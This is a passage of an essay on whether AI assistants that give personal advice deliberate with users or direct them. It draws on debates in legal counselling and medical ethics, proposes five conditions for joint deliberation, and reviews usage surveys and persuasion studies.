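# Persuasive and informational advantage of AI assistants over the users they advise

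## Counsellors, clients and the adviser's advantage

An AI assistant is a program, such as ChatGPT, Gemini or Claude, that answers questions in ordinary language. People use AI assistants to find facts and draft letters, and also ask them for advice about things like a rash, a pay offer or a friend who has stopped calling. Any adviser, human or artificial, has some advantage over the person asking, or there would be little reason to ask. If the advantage is large enough, the adviser can in effect make the decision without the person noticing.

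An employee is losing her job, and her firm offers her eight weeks' pay if she signs a release, a promise not to sue, within ten days. She pastes the letter into an AI assistant and asks whether to accept. The assistant can tell her what releases usually cover, what people in her position tend to get and which claims she may be giving up, and she can check little of it before the deadline. The assistant therefore has an informational advantage, meaning that it knows, or can produce on demand, things about the subject or about her that she cannot match or readily check. It also shapes the conversation by supplying the first list of options, putting some reasons ahead of others, and answering each doubt as fast as she can type it. If this sways her more than a human adviser would have in the same exchange, the assistant has a persuasive advantage as well. Because persuasive advantage is measured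 against another adviser rather than against the user, an assistant that knows far more employment law than she does might still persuade her no better than a solicitor would.

In joint deliberation, the client and the adviser reason together about what the client should do, and the client's own judgement settles it. In direction, the adviser in effect settles it, although the client formally makes the choice. The client signs in both cases, so telling them apart depends on five conditions, the first of which is whose ends the advice serves.

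### Hired gun, guru, collaborator

American law schools have argued since the 1970s about how much a lawyer should influence a client's decision. David Binder and Susan Price's textbook *Legal Interviewing and Counseling* (1977) set out a method called client-centred counselling, which they intended to protect the client's autonomy. Lawyer and client write down the possible courses of action and the consequences of each, the lawyer asks questions to fill the gaps, and the client chooses. The lawyer stays neutral so that her own preferences do not affect the choice. Critics saw a risk that such a lawyer becomes what they called a "hired gun", who does as the client says without further question.

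The guru, at the other end, works out what is right and persuades the client to accept it. Thomas Shaffer and Robert Cochran used that name in *Lawyers, Clients, and Moral Responsibility* (1994), though "directive" is the more common academic term. This approach has a long history. Judge Clement Haynsworth told lawyers in 1976 that "the lawyer must never forget that he is the master."

Shaffer and Cochran wanted neither. Their lawyer acts like a friend who hears that you have done something foolish. He raises the matter, may offer a tentative opinion, and leaves the decision to you. This became the collaborative model, in which professional and client work out a decision together. *Client Counseling and Moral Responsibility* (Cochran, Rhode and colleagues, 2003), a symposium that brought the rival schools together, sorts them by who controls the important decisions and whether other people's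 interests count. Cochran, who admits to favouring collaboration, suggests that the lawyer ask "What would be fair?" so that clients draw on their own values. The client has the last word, but the lawyer keeps a good deal of control. *The Counselor-at-Law* (Cochran, DiPippa and Peters, 2014) teaches a version in which the client controls most decisions while the lawyer structures the process.

Even a neutral lawyer has considerable power over a client's decision, because the lawyer structures the process. Cochran cites a client-centred textbook in which a man considers suing his neighbour over a zoning violation. The worksheet has a heading for consequences to the client, so the neighbour appears on it only as a strained relationship. The format pushes the client towards weighing the benefits and drawbacks to himself before anyone has offered an opinion. An assistant does something similar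 when it answers the severance question with a list of pros and cons.

Deborah Rhode, another contributor to the symposium, retells a case from law professor William Simon's early practice. The state had charged Mrs. Jones, an elderly black woman, with leaving the scene of a minor traffic accident, which carried up to six months in jail. The evidence was weak, and the prosecution offered probation if she pleaded no contest. When she asked Simon what she should do, he declined to say. He went through the arguments on each side and ended by saying that the plea would probably have no bad practical consequences but would not be total justice. She said that she wanted justice. Simon then brought in a more experienced lawyer, who also declined to recommend anything. This lawyer spent somewhat longer on the remote chance of jail and did not mention justice, and Mrs. Jones took the plea.

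This is a single anecdote, told by a man who came to think he had served his client badly, and Mrs. Jones heard the second account after the first, so nobody can be sure what changed her mind. Still, the mechanism is hard to doubt. Both advisers refused on principle to direct her, but they seem to have directed her anyway through what they chose to stress. Withholding a recommendation therefore does little to ensure that the client makes the decision.

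### The same quarrel in medicine

Doctors had been having a similar argument about patients. In 1992, Emanuel and Emanuel's *Four Models of the Physician-Patient Relationship* sorted the positions into four models and applied each to the same case. A 43-year-old woman, recently divorced and newly back at work, has a breast tumour that has not spread to the lymph nodes. Removing the lump and adding radiation gives her the same chance of survival as removing the breast. Given the evidence at the time, it was uncertain whether chemotherapy would help her.

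| Model | The patient's values | The doctor's role | What the doctor tells her about chemotherapy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paternalistic | Objective, and the same as the doctor's | Guardian | Have it; some hard months are worth possible extra years |
| Informative | Fixed, and known to the patient | Technical expert | The studies conflict; there is a trial if she wants to enrol |
| Interpretive | Unclear or in conflict | Counsellor | What she has said about her life seems to fit radiation alone; has the doctor understood her? |
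| Deliberative | Open to revision through discussion | Friend or teacher | Enter the trial; the care is excellent and later patients will benefit |

The paternalistic doctor corresponds to the guru, and the informative doctor is close to the hired gun. Collaboration takes two forms, and the difference between them matters a good deal for AI advice. The interpretive doctor only helps the patient find out what she wants, while the deliberative doctor also argues about what she ought to want where her health is concerned and tries to persuade her.

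Emanuel and Emanuel prefer the deliberative doctor, mainly because people have second-order desires, or desires about which desires to have. A smoker may want a cigarette and want to stop wanting it. On this view, autonomy includes the ability to examine and change one's preferences, which people often do by talking to someone who disagrees. The informative model takes the patient's values as given, so it leaves no room for examining or changing them.

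Emanuel and Emanuel consider several objections to the deliberative model. Doctors have no special knowledge of how health ranks against everything else in a life, and their advice would vary with their own values. Most patients come for treatment, not a moral discussion, and deliberation can slide into paternalism without anyone intending it. Emanuel and Emanuel answer that persuading differs from imposing, and that patients already choose doctors partly for their values, as when a pregnant woman looks for an obstetrician who orders few tests. The interpretive model carries a similar risk of paternalism, because a hurried doctor may present his own values as the patient's, and a frightened patient may accept them.

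If they are right, an adviser can try to change someone's mind and still be deliberating with her. An assistant does not direct the employee merely by arguing that she is underrating her legal claim. Whether it directs her depends on how the argument influences her and whether she could have resisted it.

### The balance that collaboration assumes

All collaborative models assume that the professional knows the field and that the client knows her own life and aims better than the professional ever could. Paul Tremblay, who speaks for the client-centred school in the symposium, bases the lawyer's neutrality on this division of knowledge. He argues that whether to settle a case depends on the client's tolerance for risk and what would let her sleep, and that the lawyer has no expertise in either. In the severance case, the employee knows that her savings will last four months, that she needs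 a good reference, and that the thought of a lawsuit makes her ill. An adviser who lacks those facts cannot work out alone what she should do.

However, Tremblay limits the client's authority. Harm to third parties does not concern her alone, and a lawyer may see it as well as she does or better. Suppose the release also forbids her to talk about a dangerous machine on the shop floor. She still decides how much she minds a dispute, but an adviser can properly press her on the danger to her former colleagues.

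Even between human advisers and clients, power is only roughly balanced. Cochran and colleagues list several things that upset the balance between lawyer and client: the lawyer's command of the law, the lawyer's big desk, and differences of age, education, class or race. Sometimes the client has more power, as a chief executive does with a company's own lawyer. Cochran recommends that a lawyer who holds most of the power push less hard in moral discussion, while one facing a powerful client can speak freely. He says the lawyer should also consider whether the client could go elsewhere, which a defendant with a court-appointed lawyer often cannot.

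Replacing a human adviser with an AI assistant gives both sides new advantages. The assistant can cover employment law, tax and the local job market in one reply, where a human adviser would usually have to send the client to someone else. It may also know things about her that a human adviser would not. A user who has written to an assistant for months has left a record of her debts, quarrels and fears. The assistant can draw on that record for personalisation, which means fitting replies to what it has been told, remembers or infers about its user. It can have the record without knowing which aim she would give up last, and whether the record makes it more persuasive is an empirical question. The user, for her part, has freedoms that few clients have. She can close the window, show the same letter to a rival assistant, or repeat a basic question many times without embarrassment or a bill.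 Under Cochran's rule, an assistant should press gently where she cannot check what it tells her, and it has less reason to hold back where she can.

### How many people ask, and about what

*Americans and AI 2026*, a Pew Research Center survey of 5,119 people in February 2026, found that 49% of American adults use chatbots (Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues, 2026). One adult in five uses them for medical advice, and one in ten for emotional support or advice. 44% of adults use ChatGPT. This concentration weakens one defence of the deliberative doctor, that patients can choose a different doctor, because people have thousands of obstetricians to choose from but only a handful of assistants.

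Other surveys give different figures, mostly because they measure different things. *1 in 3 Adults Are Turning to AI Chatbots for Health Information* (2026), by the US health policy research organisation KFF, found that 32% of adults had sought health information from a chatbot in the past year; "information" is a broader category than Pew's "medical advice". A later KFF poll (2026) found that 29% used AI for health at least monthly, up from 17% two years earlier. The Elon University and Washington Post poll reported by Newsday found that 27% of Americans bring personal, emotional or social queries to chatbots, but this includes entertainment and romantic chat. In Britain, Enock and Margetts's *Large Language Models in the UK* found that 31% of regular users had sought personal and emotional support, which included help with decisions. Two thirds of respondents trusted these systems for health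 information, and 38% trusted them for relationship advice.

Conversation logs show what people type, which surveys cannot. Anthropic's *How people ask Claude for personal guidance* (2026) began with a million conversations from March and April 2026 and narrowed them to about 639,000 from separate users. In roughly 38,000 of these, or 6%, users asked what they specifically should do in their personal lives. Health and wellness made up 27% of these requests, careers 26%, relationships 12% and personal finance 11%. David Deming, a co-author of OpenAI's own study of ChatGPT usage, told Marketplace (2025) that "practical guidance" was the biggest use of all. His category includes workout plans and other tailored instructions, so his finding is compatible with Anthropic's 6%.

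Many of these users may have no other adviser. Only 22% of the guidance-seekers in Anthropic's sample mentioned having sought support elsewhere, though others may have done so without mentioning it. Some told Claude that they could not afford or reach a professional. KFF found that one in five people who use AI for health gave cost or access as a major reason. *From Diagnoses to Treatments, Why Americans Use AI Chatbots for Health* (Yam, 2026) reports that nearly all Americans who use chatbots for health find the information helpful, but people can be just as pleased with advice that made the decision for them.

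The wording of a request partly shows what role a user is giving the assistant. *LLMs as Oracles* (Cheng, Lam and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes asking a model to be a decision-maker ("What should my fitness goals be?") from asking it to be a strategist ("What are some approaches for identifying fitness goals?"). In two public collections of chats, a little under half of the requests about choosing an action asked the model to be a decision-maker. The researchers also had 52 regular users donate labels from their own chat histories, covering 140,834 messages between December 2022 and August 2026. The share of decision-maker requests rose over time (a correlation of 0.72) and the share of strategist requests fell (−0.63). These correlations measure how steady the trends were, not how large, and 52 people who already used chatbots for personal matters do not represent everyone.

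Only 12 of the 52 participants correctly named the role they used most often. They ranked decision-maker fourth among their uses, but it came first in the logs. When asked how they would like an assistant to answer personal questions, 24 wanted an even balance between being given an answer and being helped to think, 22 leaned towards help with thinking, and six leaned towards being given an answer. A user's request for a verdict is therefore weak evidence that she would want one on reflection.

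### How to read a persuasion experiment

Logs record the request and the reply, but rarely how much the reply changed the user's views. Researchers measure this with experiments, most of which share a design that a hypothetical example can illustrate.

In an example experiment, 600 people rate from 0 to 100 how much they agree with the statement "Workers should always ask for more before they sign a severance agreement." A computer then assigns them at random to three groups of 200. One group chats with an AI assistant instructed to argue for the statement. Another chats with a human employment adviser who has the same instructions. The third chats with an AI assistant about houseplants. Everyone then rates the statement again.

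| Group | Average before | Average after | Change | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Assistant argues for the statement | 49 | 61 | +12 | 10 pp |
| Human adviser argues for it | 51 | 59 | +8 | 6 pp |
| Houseplants | 50 | 52 | +2 | none, by definition |

The houseplant group is the active control. Its members also have a ten-minute conversation, but on an unrelated topic and with no attempt to persuade them. The group's two-point rise shows how much ratings change when people only chat and answer the same question twice. Subtracting that rise from the other groups' changes leaves effects of 10 and 6 percentage points (pp). Random assignment justifies the subtraction because it leaves only chance differences between the groups at the start. Published studies usually use a regression that adjusts for the first rating, which gives much the same answer in large samples.

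The assistant's effect here is 10 points and the human's is 6, so the assistant's persuasive advantage is 4 points. A headline could describe the same result by calling the assistant 67% more persuasive. A study without a human group can measure the assistant's effect but not its advantage over a human.

The smaller figure is also less certain relative to its size. If individual changes have a standard deviation of 20 points, the standard error of a difference between two groups of 200 is 20 × √(1/200 + 1/200), or 2 points. The 95% interval is therefore the estimate plus or minus about 3.9 points, which gives a range of about 6 to 14 points for the assistant's effect and just above 0 to 8 for its advantage over the human.

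An effect of 10 points is an average. Everyone might have moved by 10 points, or a fifth of the group by 50 and the rest not at all, so it does not mean that one person in ten changed sides. Researchers have to measure separately whether anyone later asked an employer for more money and whether the arguments that worked were true.

The assistant's instructions matter most when someone applies such a number to everyday advice. Assistants have out-persuaded expert humans in contests of this kind, but the researchers had told them which side to take. The employee with the letter asked an open question, so how much the answer sways her depends on what an assistant does when nobody has asked it to persuade.

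## Setting the standard: joint deliberation or direction

Suppose the employee's agreement that she should ask for more money rises by ten points after she talks to the assistant. She may have followed an argument about the claims she was giving up, or she may have trusted the assistant's confident tone. The rise would be the same in either case, so the standard for whether the assistant deliberated with her or directed her must be based on how the change came about.

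No single author supplies such a standard, so the five conditions below combine ideas from Thomas Hobbes on counsel, Jürgen Habermas on communication, Eric Wiland on advice and Alison Hills on moral deference.

1. The user's own ends fix the question.
2. Reasons change the user's mind, rather than the adviser's standing.
3. Each party can move the other.
4. The user can see which way the adviser leans and how it chose what to mention.
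5. The user can check the advice, delay or refuse.

### Counsel and command

The oldest source is Hobbes's *Leviathan* (1651). Hobbes complained that people confuse counsel with command because both are phrased as "do this". A commander gives no reason beyond his own will, whereas a counsellor argues from the benefit to the person he advises. Counsel never obliges anyone, since whoever ignores it bears the harm himself. Hobbes adds that if someone promises beforehand to follow the counsel, it becomes a command. An employee who resolves in advance to do whatever an AI assistant recommends has therefore turned its advice into commands herself.

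Hobbes did not think wording shows whether something is really advice. A counsellor claims to seek the other person's good, whatever he intends, and a ruler may soften an order by giving it "in the tune and phrase of counsel". So Hobbes's first requirement for a good counsellor is that his ends and interests be consistent with those of the person he counsels.

This is the source of the condition about the user's ends. The condition fails when the adviser answers a different question from the user's. The employee wants to know whether she can get to her next job without running out of money, and an adviser who only looks for the largest payment has replaced her end with another. It fails more badly when the adviser sets the goal for their own convenience. Open Casebook's *Unit 4*, a teaching collection on plea bargaining, includes an article in which law professor Steven Zeidman describes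 the case of Hernando Williams, who pleaded guilty to murder on his lawyers' advice and received a death sentence. One of those lawyers later testified that the defence team had spent more than a year wearing down Williams's wish to plead not guilty, using psychiatric information they had gathered for another purpose. "Our strategy was developed to accommodate us and not our client," he said. The court let the plea stand, reasoning that even strong urging by a lawyer does not invalidate a plea.

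The condition allows the user's goals to be discussed and changed. Emanuel and Emanuel's deliberative doctor argues with patients about what they should want. This can meet the condition if the doctor raises the matter as a question and does not give advice that assumes his own answer.

### Reasons that do the work

Hobbes also had a low opinion of advice that rests on "authority of books", because a citation shows only that somebody held an opinion. Hills illustrates a modern version of this worry with her best-known example, in which Eleanor wonders about eating meat. A reliable friend tells her that it is wrong, and she accepts this without further thought. Eleanor may now have a true belief, but she lacks what Hills calls moral understanding, because she cannot explain the belief in her own words and would not know how to answer if someone asked her about leather.

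*People defer to AI moral advice, but not blindly* (Landes, Francis and Everett, 2026) takes this distinction from Hills and applies it to AI advice. When a physicist tells you that there are more than four phases of matter, you believe it because the physicist seems to know. A friend who tells you not to buy a downhill mountain bike may know little about your taste in bikes, but she can remind you that you want it for five flat, paved miles to work, and then you can see for yourself why it's a poor choice. The two kinds of influence often mix. You might decide against the bike partly because of the commute and partly because you trust your friend, which philosophers call partial deference.

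The employee cannot learn employment law in ten days, so she will have to take some facts on trust, such as what a release usually covers. The condition applies to how she gets from those facts to a decision about what to do. It fails if she can give no reason for her decision except that the assistant recommended it, or if the recommendation would have had the same effect on her without any explanation.

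Wiland is more relaxed about trust than Hills. His *Guided by Voices* (2021) treats advice as shared reasoning, in which adviser and advised form a "we". On his account, the two can act together on reasons that only one of them fully grasps, so the person advised need not be able to reproduce the whole argument alone. That seems right when the adviser is an old friend who treats your problem as a shared one. It is unclear whether an assistant can do this, and until that is settled, Hills's stricter test is safer for AI advice.

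Landes and colleagues use this distinction to argue that a language model has no commitment to truth, but that this stops mattering once the user weighs the model's reasons herself, because her own judgement then supports the belief. They are right about the reasons the model gives her. But her judgement protects her much less against a false claim that she cannot recognise as false, and not at all against a consideration that the model left out.

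### Mutual openness, visible selection and the freedom to check

In Hobbes's account, counsel is one-way. The counsellor sets out the consequences, the person he advises decides, and the counsellor need not learn anything. The idea that each party can influence the other comes from Wiland and from Habermas, who distinguishes two uses of talk in *The Theory of Communicative Action* (1981). In communicative action, people try to reach an understanding. Each claims that what he says is true, that what he proposes is right, and that he means it, and the others may challenge any of these claims. In strategic action, a speaker uses talk to bring about a result he has already chosen.

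Openness means responding to reasons. An adviser fails this condition if it meets every objection by rewording the same recommendation. It also fails if it gives way as soon as the user shows displeasure, though that failure is easier to miss because it looks like respect. If the employee mentions that her manager has promised her a reference only if she signs, the recommendation may well need to change. If she only says for the third time that she would rather not fight, the recommendation should stay the same, unless she is telling the adviser something about her goals that it had missed.

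Habermas's most troubling case is concealed strategic action, in which one party believes that both are trying to reach an understanding while the other is working towards a result. The condition of visible selection guards against this. Every adviser has leanings and leaves things out, but an adviser fails the condition when the user can't see that. An assistant might give an employee six reasons to sign and two to negotiate, and never mention that she could ask for more time. The reply would look balanced, and nothing in it would show her that an option was missing.

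Hobbes thought that the freedom to interrupt was a large part of what separates counsel from oratory. He called advice pressed with vehemence "exhortation" and thought a speaker should use it only before a crowd, because a single listener "may interrupt him and examine his reasons more rigorously". He also advised hearing counsellors separately, so that the listener could question each one. An AI assistant does well on this point, since the user can interrupt it as often as they like. But users lose the freedom to check or refuse advice when a deadline, a cost or an appeal to urgency leaves them with one adviser and no time.

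Delay can change a decision. In an essay that Open Casebook also reprints, defence lawyer Abbe Smith describes Benny, a nineteen-year-old charged with armed carjacking, who refused a favourable plea offer even though his lawyers thought refusing would ruin him. The prosecution then took a long time to get an indictment, made the offer again and left it open for nearly a year, and Benny accepted. Smith credits luck and time, which let him experience jail and grow up a little, but also colleagues who pestered him for months. The delay gave Benny more time to think and his advisers more chances to press him, and it is hard to tell from outside which had more effect.

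All five conditions come in degrees, and falling short on one does not always amount to direction. A patient who knows which way her doctor leans, and can easily see another doctor, may take a recommendation on trust and still make the decision herself. Hidden selection becomes dangerous when the user has no practical way to check it, because then nothing she does can correct the adviser. The conditions also require different kinds of evidence. A transcript can show whether an assistant asked about the user's ends, declared a leaning or changed its recommendation after a good objection, but not why the user changed her mind. Only a reader who knows the subject will spot what the assistant omitted.

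### Can unequal parties deliberate?

A sceptic could say that this standard is useless, because no user could meet it with an adviser that knows so much more than she does.

1. In joint deliberation, the advised person's own judgement settles the matter.
2. Her judgement settles it only if she can tell good reasons from bad ones.
3. Someone who knows far less than her adviser cannot tell the adviser's good reasons from the bad ones.
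4. An AI assistant knows far more than most of its users about most of what they ask.
5. So most users cannot deliberate with an assistant, and its advice to them is direction.

Marin (2024) gives the third premise some support with the example of someone who hears the case for and against a healthy diet but cannot judge how strong the reasons are. Small circumstances, such as which side speaks first, will then decide the outcome. If the reasons change the listener's attitude to the diet, this still counts as rational persuasion on the account in Thomas Mitchell and Thomas Douglas's *Wrongful Rational Persuasion Online* (2024). The example also exposes a gap in the argument. When the listener's judgement does not settle the matter, chance might settle it instead of the adviser. This gap closes in a conversation with a single assistant, because the assistant determines which reason comes first.

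The argument would also apply to every doctor and lawyer. Both have always known more than the people they advise, so if the argument is sound, no layperson has ever deliberated with either. History makes it hard to defend the argument by saying that informed consent was always for show. Strauss, a law professor who wanted lawyers to adopt informed consent, recalls that doctors traditionally had no duty to give patients full information, or even any, and that nobody expected them to. Lawyers helped to change that from the 1950s onwards. The rules about what doctors had to tell patients and who had to agree to the treatment changed, though doctors knew no less medicine than before. The size of the gap in knowledge therefore cannot by itself determine whether advice is direction.

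The third premise fails because it confuses producing a reason with assessing one. You could not have listed the faults of a downhill bike, but you can see that a flat commute counts against buying one. A patient who cannot read a clinical trial can often still tell whether a reason bears on something she cares about. She can ask what would have to be true for the advice to be wrong, and if the decision depends on one fact, she can ask someone else about it. Moreover, people seek counsel because the adviser knows more than they do. Hobbes held that nobody is a good counsellor except in business he has studied and thought about at length.

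Equal knowledge does not guarantee deliberation either. Franz Ingelfinger, a former editor of the *New England Journal of Medicine* and a specialist in diseases of the oesophagus, knew as much as his doctors did when he developed cancer there, but he wanted direction. The Incidental Economist's *Two cheers for medical paternalism* quotes Ingelfinger, who felt immense relief after taking the advice to find someone who would "in a paternalistic manner assume responsibility for my care".

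Inequality does not rule out joint deliberation, but the wider the gap, the more it matters whether people can see how their adviser selects information and are free to check it. Stephen Ellmann observed in *Lawyers and Clients* (1987) that clients who have economic leverage over their lawyers, have comparable expertise, or are unusually aggressive may well get services closely fitted to their own objectives. Clients without those advantages have less control. The comparison with doctors also understates the risk from assistants in two ways. Doctors work under professional duties that a court or licensing board can enforce. And a doctor's advantage usually stops at medicine, so the patient remains the authority on her own life, whereas an assistant with months of her messages may know a good deal about that too.

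### Mrs. Jones and the order of the facts

In *Lawyer Advice and Client Autonomy*, William Simon (1991) raises a harder objection, which has little to do with who knows more. He gives a fuller account of Mrs. Jones's case than Rhode's retelling. Mrs. Jones was sixty-five, a churchgoer and homeowner who had never been in trouble with the police. By her account, the other driver had hit her from behind and driven off, then reported her for leaving the scene. The police took that driver's word without investigating. At the station they called Mrs. Jones by her first name and the much younger white driver "Mrs. Strelski". The physical evidence favoured Mrs. Jones. Her car had a dent and a chip of the other car's paint at the back, and the other car had a matching dent and a chip of her paint at the front.

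She also had two chances to win, because if she lost before a judge, she could ask for a new trial before a jury. The plea would spare her both trials. It meant about six months' probation and a criminal record that she could apply to have sealed after a year. Simon doubted that the record would do her practical harm, since she lived mainly on Social Security, but it troubled him that she would never be vindicated.

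Simon talked to Mrs. Jones and her minister at the courthouse for about ten minutes, and for half of that time they argued about whether he would tell her what to do. "You're the expert," they said. Simon had never tried a case, and he refused. He then went through the considerations, ending with the drawbacks of the plea. His friend, who had long experience of traffic cases, went through the same considerations but ended with the drawbacks of a trial. According to Rhode's version, Mrs. Jones chose a trial after talking to Simon and the plea after talking to his friend.

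Simon concludes that lawyers steer clients through what they include, how they order it, what they stress, and even their tone and facial expressions. His strongest evidence is that both lawyers told Mrs. Jones about jail, which they thought extremely unlikely, but not that she could argue that the prosecution was racially discriminatory. That defence was also unlikely to succeed, but Simon puts its chances no lower than the chances of jail, so probability cannot explain why they raised only one of the two. He suspects two other causes: lawyers' training teaches them to take a penalty written in a statute more seriously than a grievance, and a client who never hears of a defence cannot blame her lawyer when it fails.

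Simon also questions the distinction between respecting someone's autonomy and acting in her best interests. Mrs. Jones did not want to decide, so respecting her wishes would have meant deciding for her. Simon had felt the same way when a paediatrician took him through the probabilities involved in vaccinating his baby son against whooping cough. He found it oppressive, and was relieved when she added that she had given the vaccine to her own child. He argues that a thoughtful defender of autonomy and a thoughtful paternalist would both talk to the client at length, start with assumptions about what people in her position usually want, and correct those assumptions as they got to know her. For many legal decisions, he sees no test of autonomy that is entirely independent of the client's best interests. If he is right, calling advice "direction" may mean little more than that the advice is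 bad.

Defenders of client-centred counselling can answer that the two lawyers did it badly, in a hurry and with too little neutrality. Simon responds that time is nearly always short and unbiased framing is often too difficult. An assistant has more time than a lawyer in a courthouse corridor, though its user may not. Binder and Price, whose textbook had asked lawyers to stay neutral, moved some way towards their critics in a 1991 revision with Paul Bergman. The revision allowed a lawyer to give an opinion on request if she knew the client's values well enough, and to offer one unasked in a few situations, such as when the client could not decide. Zeidman points out that this change exposes them to the same complaints about the traditional lawyer that had given rise to client-centred counselling.

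An adviser can also do harm by staying silent. Zeidman discusses the case of Oscar Boria, who turned down a plea offer of one to three years, went to trial and received twenty years to life. His lawyer had told him that his chances were slim but never gave an opinion on whether to accept the offer. A federal appeals court held that Boria had a constitutional right to that opinion.

A better answer to Simon accepts his proof that no adviser can avoid selecting, but adds that an adviser can show the selection to the person she is advising. We don't need to know which choice was best for Mrs. Jones to judge whether she could see and challenge each lawyer's leaning. The standard is therefore partly independent of judgements about her interests, but not fully, because someone still has to judge which omissions mattered, and that depends on what was important to her.

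Here is how the two conversations fare under the five conditions.

| Condition | Simon's talk | His friend's talk |
|---|---|---|
| The user's ends | He inferred that she prized her dignity | By Simon's account, he took her to care only about avoiding punishment, though she had just asked for justice |
| Reasons that do the work | His last phrase, about justice, seemed to decide the matter | Much the same considerations in a different order led to the opposite choice |
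| Mutual openness | He carried her answer back to his friend, but her request for an opinion did not move him | He met her answer with disbelief and went to talk to her himself |
| Visible selection | He kept his leaning out of his words but not out of his manner, and left out the discrimination defence | He did the same, and left out justice as well |
| Freedom to check or refuse | She had her minister beside her, and she refused the plea | She had already refused once, and a second lawyer came to discuss it again |

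On this reading, both conversations were direction, and they failed most clearly on visible selection. Mrs. Jones could not have asked about a defence she had never heard of, or argued with an opinion conveyed only by tone of voice. The verdict on reasons is less certain, because the friend also said more about jail, and a client might reasonably give weight to that. Mrs. Jones kept the legal power to refuse throughout, but it protected her less than it seems, because she had to use it at the courthouse, within minutes, with no lawyer to consult except the two who were steering her.

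Each lawyer could have fixed much of this in a sentence or two. Simon might have told Mrs. Jones that he leaned against the plea because he thought vindication mattered to her, and asked whether it did. Her answer would have helped him too. Friends who read his drafts later suggested that he might have been projecting his own "liberal upper-class moralism" onto her. He still thinks he read her correctly, though with less confidence, and only she could have told him. If the other lawyer, his friend, had also stated his leaning, she could have compared two open opinions. Hobbes recommended hearing counsellors separately so that one could examine the grounds of each one's advice. Mrs. Jones did hear hers separately, but both hid their leanings and the reasons for them, which she most needed to examine.

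Stating an opinion also carries a risk. Simon believes that if he had told his client what to do, she would have done it at once, without needing an explanation. With a client like that, making the adviser's selection visible conflicts with having her decide on the reasons, because the more openly he states a view, the more likely she is simply to adopt it. The adviser can reduce the conflict by asking about her ends first, giving his reasons before his verdict, and admitting how little he knows. Simon, for example, had never tried a case, and telling her so would have helped her judge how much weight to give his opinion.

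### Warmth as a method

In *Lawyers and Clients*, Ellmann mainly criticised the client-centred school, whose members saw their approach as the cure for domineering lawyers. Client-centred lawyers learn to listen with empathy, suspend judgement and reflect a client's feelings back to her. Ellmann argued that these techniques can manipulate clients. The techniques encourage a client to trust her lawyer and disclose things she might otherwise have kept back, and lawyers use them partly for that reason. A client who would have resisted an order may go along with a lawyer who seems to understand her.

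This challenge is awkward because nothing obviously improper happens. *Technology, autonomy, and manipulation* distinguishes manipulation from persuasion, coercion, deception and nudging. A sympathetic manner need not involve force or lies, but it can still get a client to accept advice for a reason unrelated to the advice.

One reply is that frightened people cannot deliberate until somebody calms them down. Simon describes a client whom the welfare department had accused, more or less accurately, of a small fraud. She was sobbing, could not tell her story, and begged him to say that she could not go to jail. He said it, although he did not know the law and there was a small chance that she could. She grew calm enough to talk. He never corrected the statement, because he thought the truth would leave her unable to think about anything else. His kindness helped her take part, but she made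 her later decisions without knowing about a risk she had specifically asked about. The lie therefore fails the five conditions, although sympathy alone would have met them.

A second reply is that the client would face other influences even if the lawyer exerted none. Clients also manipulate lawyers, and the pressure of a courthouse or a deadline can affect a client more than any adviser does. Ellmann discussed manipulation by clients and by context in his answer to a critic later in 1987. The point is fair, but other pressures on a client do not excuse an adviser who adds to them.

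In *Fortress in the Sand*, Kruse (2006) argues that client-centred practice contains several values. She describes five approaches to it, from representing the whole person to simply doing what the client directs. They are meant to help a lawyer judge when to intervene in a client's decision and how forcefully. This helps the lawyer more than the client, who sees only the intervention.

The client needs a test she could apply herself, and a reasonable one is whether the influence would last if the assistant explained it. She would probably stay as calm as before if it said, "I am being gentle because you seem frightened," but not if it said, "I am being gentle so that you will go along with me." An assistant's manner is partly a design choice, so the same question can be put to its developer.

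### Good reasons at the wrong moment

So far the suspect influences have been ordering, omission and charm. George Tsai challenges advice that contains only good reasons, which most writers have assumed is safe. Cholbi (2016) notes that John Stuart Mill's objections to paternalism rule out compulsion and control but permit reasoning with people, persuading them and entreating them. On one interpretation, paternalism is objectionable mainly because it bypasses a person's reason, which an honest argument does not do.

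Tsai (2014) argues in *Rational Persuasion as Paternalism* that offering someone reasons can itself be paternalistic. It is paternalistic when the persuader acts out of distrust of her ability to decide, and offering the reasons both conveys that distrust and intrudes on a matter that is hers to work out. Suppose the employee tells the assistant she wants to sleep on the letter, and it replies with nine sound reasons for rejecting the offer. By morning she is weighing the assistant's reasons, and she may never get to the ones she would have found by herself.

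It is unclear whether an assistant can distrust anybody, but its developers can. A company might instruct it to keep supplying reasons because it expects users to decide badly. But the nine reasons would crowd out her thinking whatever the motive, so the part of Tsai's account about intrusion applies to assistants more easily than the part about motive.

Several philosophers accept that Tsai has identified a problem with rational persuasion but disagree about what it is. *Rational Persuasion, Paternalism, and Respect*, a direct comment on his article, agrees that rational persuasion can fail to respect a person, but locates the wrong in acting against her will. On its reading, Tsai locates the wrong in damage to the value of her life. If the wrong lies in acting against her will, the nine reasons do not wrong the employee if she asked for every argument against signing, but even two might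 be too many if she asked for a night to think. Bondy (2024) argues that rational persuasion, if it is paternalistic at all, is epistemically paternalistic, meaning that it interferes with a person's inquiry to benefit her understanding. On that view, the assistant has interfered with how the employee finds things out, but not with her choice about the job.

Galley (2026), in *The Ethics of Persuasion*, holds that giving people reasons in order to change their minds on moral matters is an essential way of recognising that they can reason. If the same holds for practical advice, an adviser can also fail someone by holding back. An assistant that withheld the strongest argument against signing because it might upset her would treat her as less capable than one that set the argument out plainly. This is compatible with Tsai's view that an adviser can show distrust of someone's judgement by offering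 reasons, since withholding reasons can show the same distrust.

Whether an argument is welcome or intrusive depends largely on whether the person asked for it, and when. *The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants* (2024), a report led by researchers at Google DeepMind, treats rational persuasion as generally unproblematic but considers Tsai's worry about it for transformative choices, which can change what a person values, such as whether to have a child. It suggests that such worries may affect what advice an assistant can permissibly give, how it should present that advice, and whether the user must have asked for it first. An ordinary request for help does not answer all of those questions. Most of the chatbot users whom Cheng and colleagues surveyed wanted help with thinking at least as much as they wanted answers. Such a user may want the assistant to ask what she has already considered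 before it offers its own reasons, and her freedom to delay applies at that stage too.

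## Measuring how far assistants out-persuade people

An assistant's persuasiveness partly determines how much it strains the five conditions. Until 2025, studies usually found that language models persuade about as well as people do. For *A Meta-Analysis of the Persuasive Power of Large Language Models*, Hölbling, Maier and Feuerriegel (2025) searched for experiments, up to May 2025, that compared a model directly with human persuaders. Only seven of the 112 papers they screened met their criteria, providing 12 comparisons and 17,422 participants. On average, the models were more persuasive by 0.02 standard deviations, with a 95% interval from −0.05 to 0.09. With the standard deviation of 20 points from the severance example, 0.02 is less than half a point on a 100-point scale.

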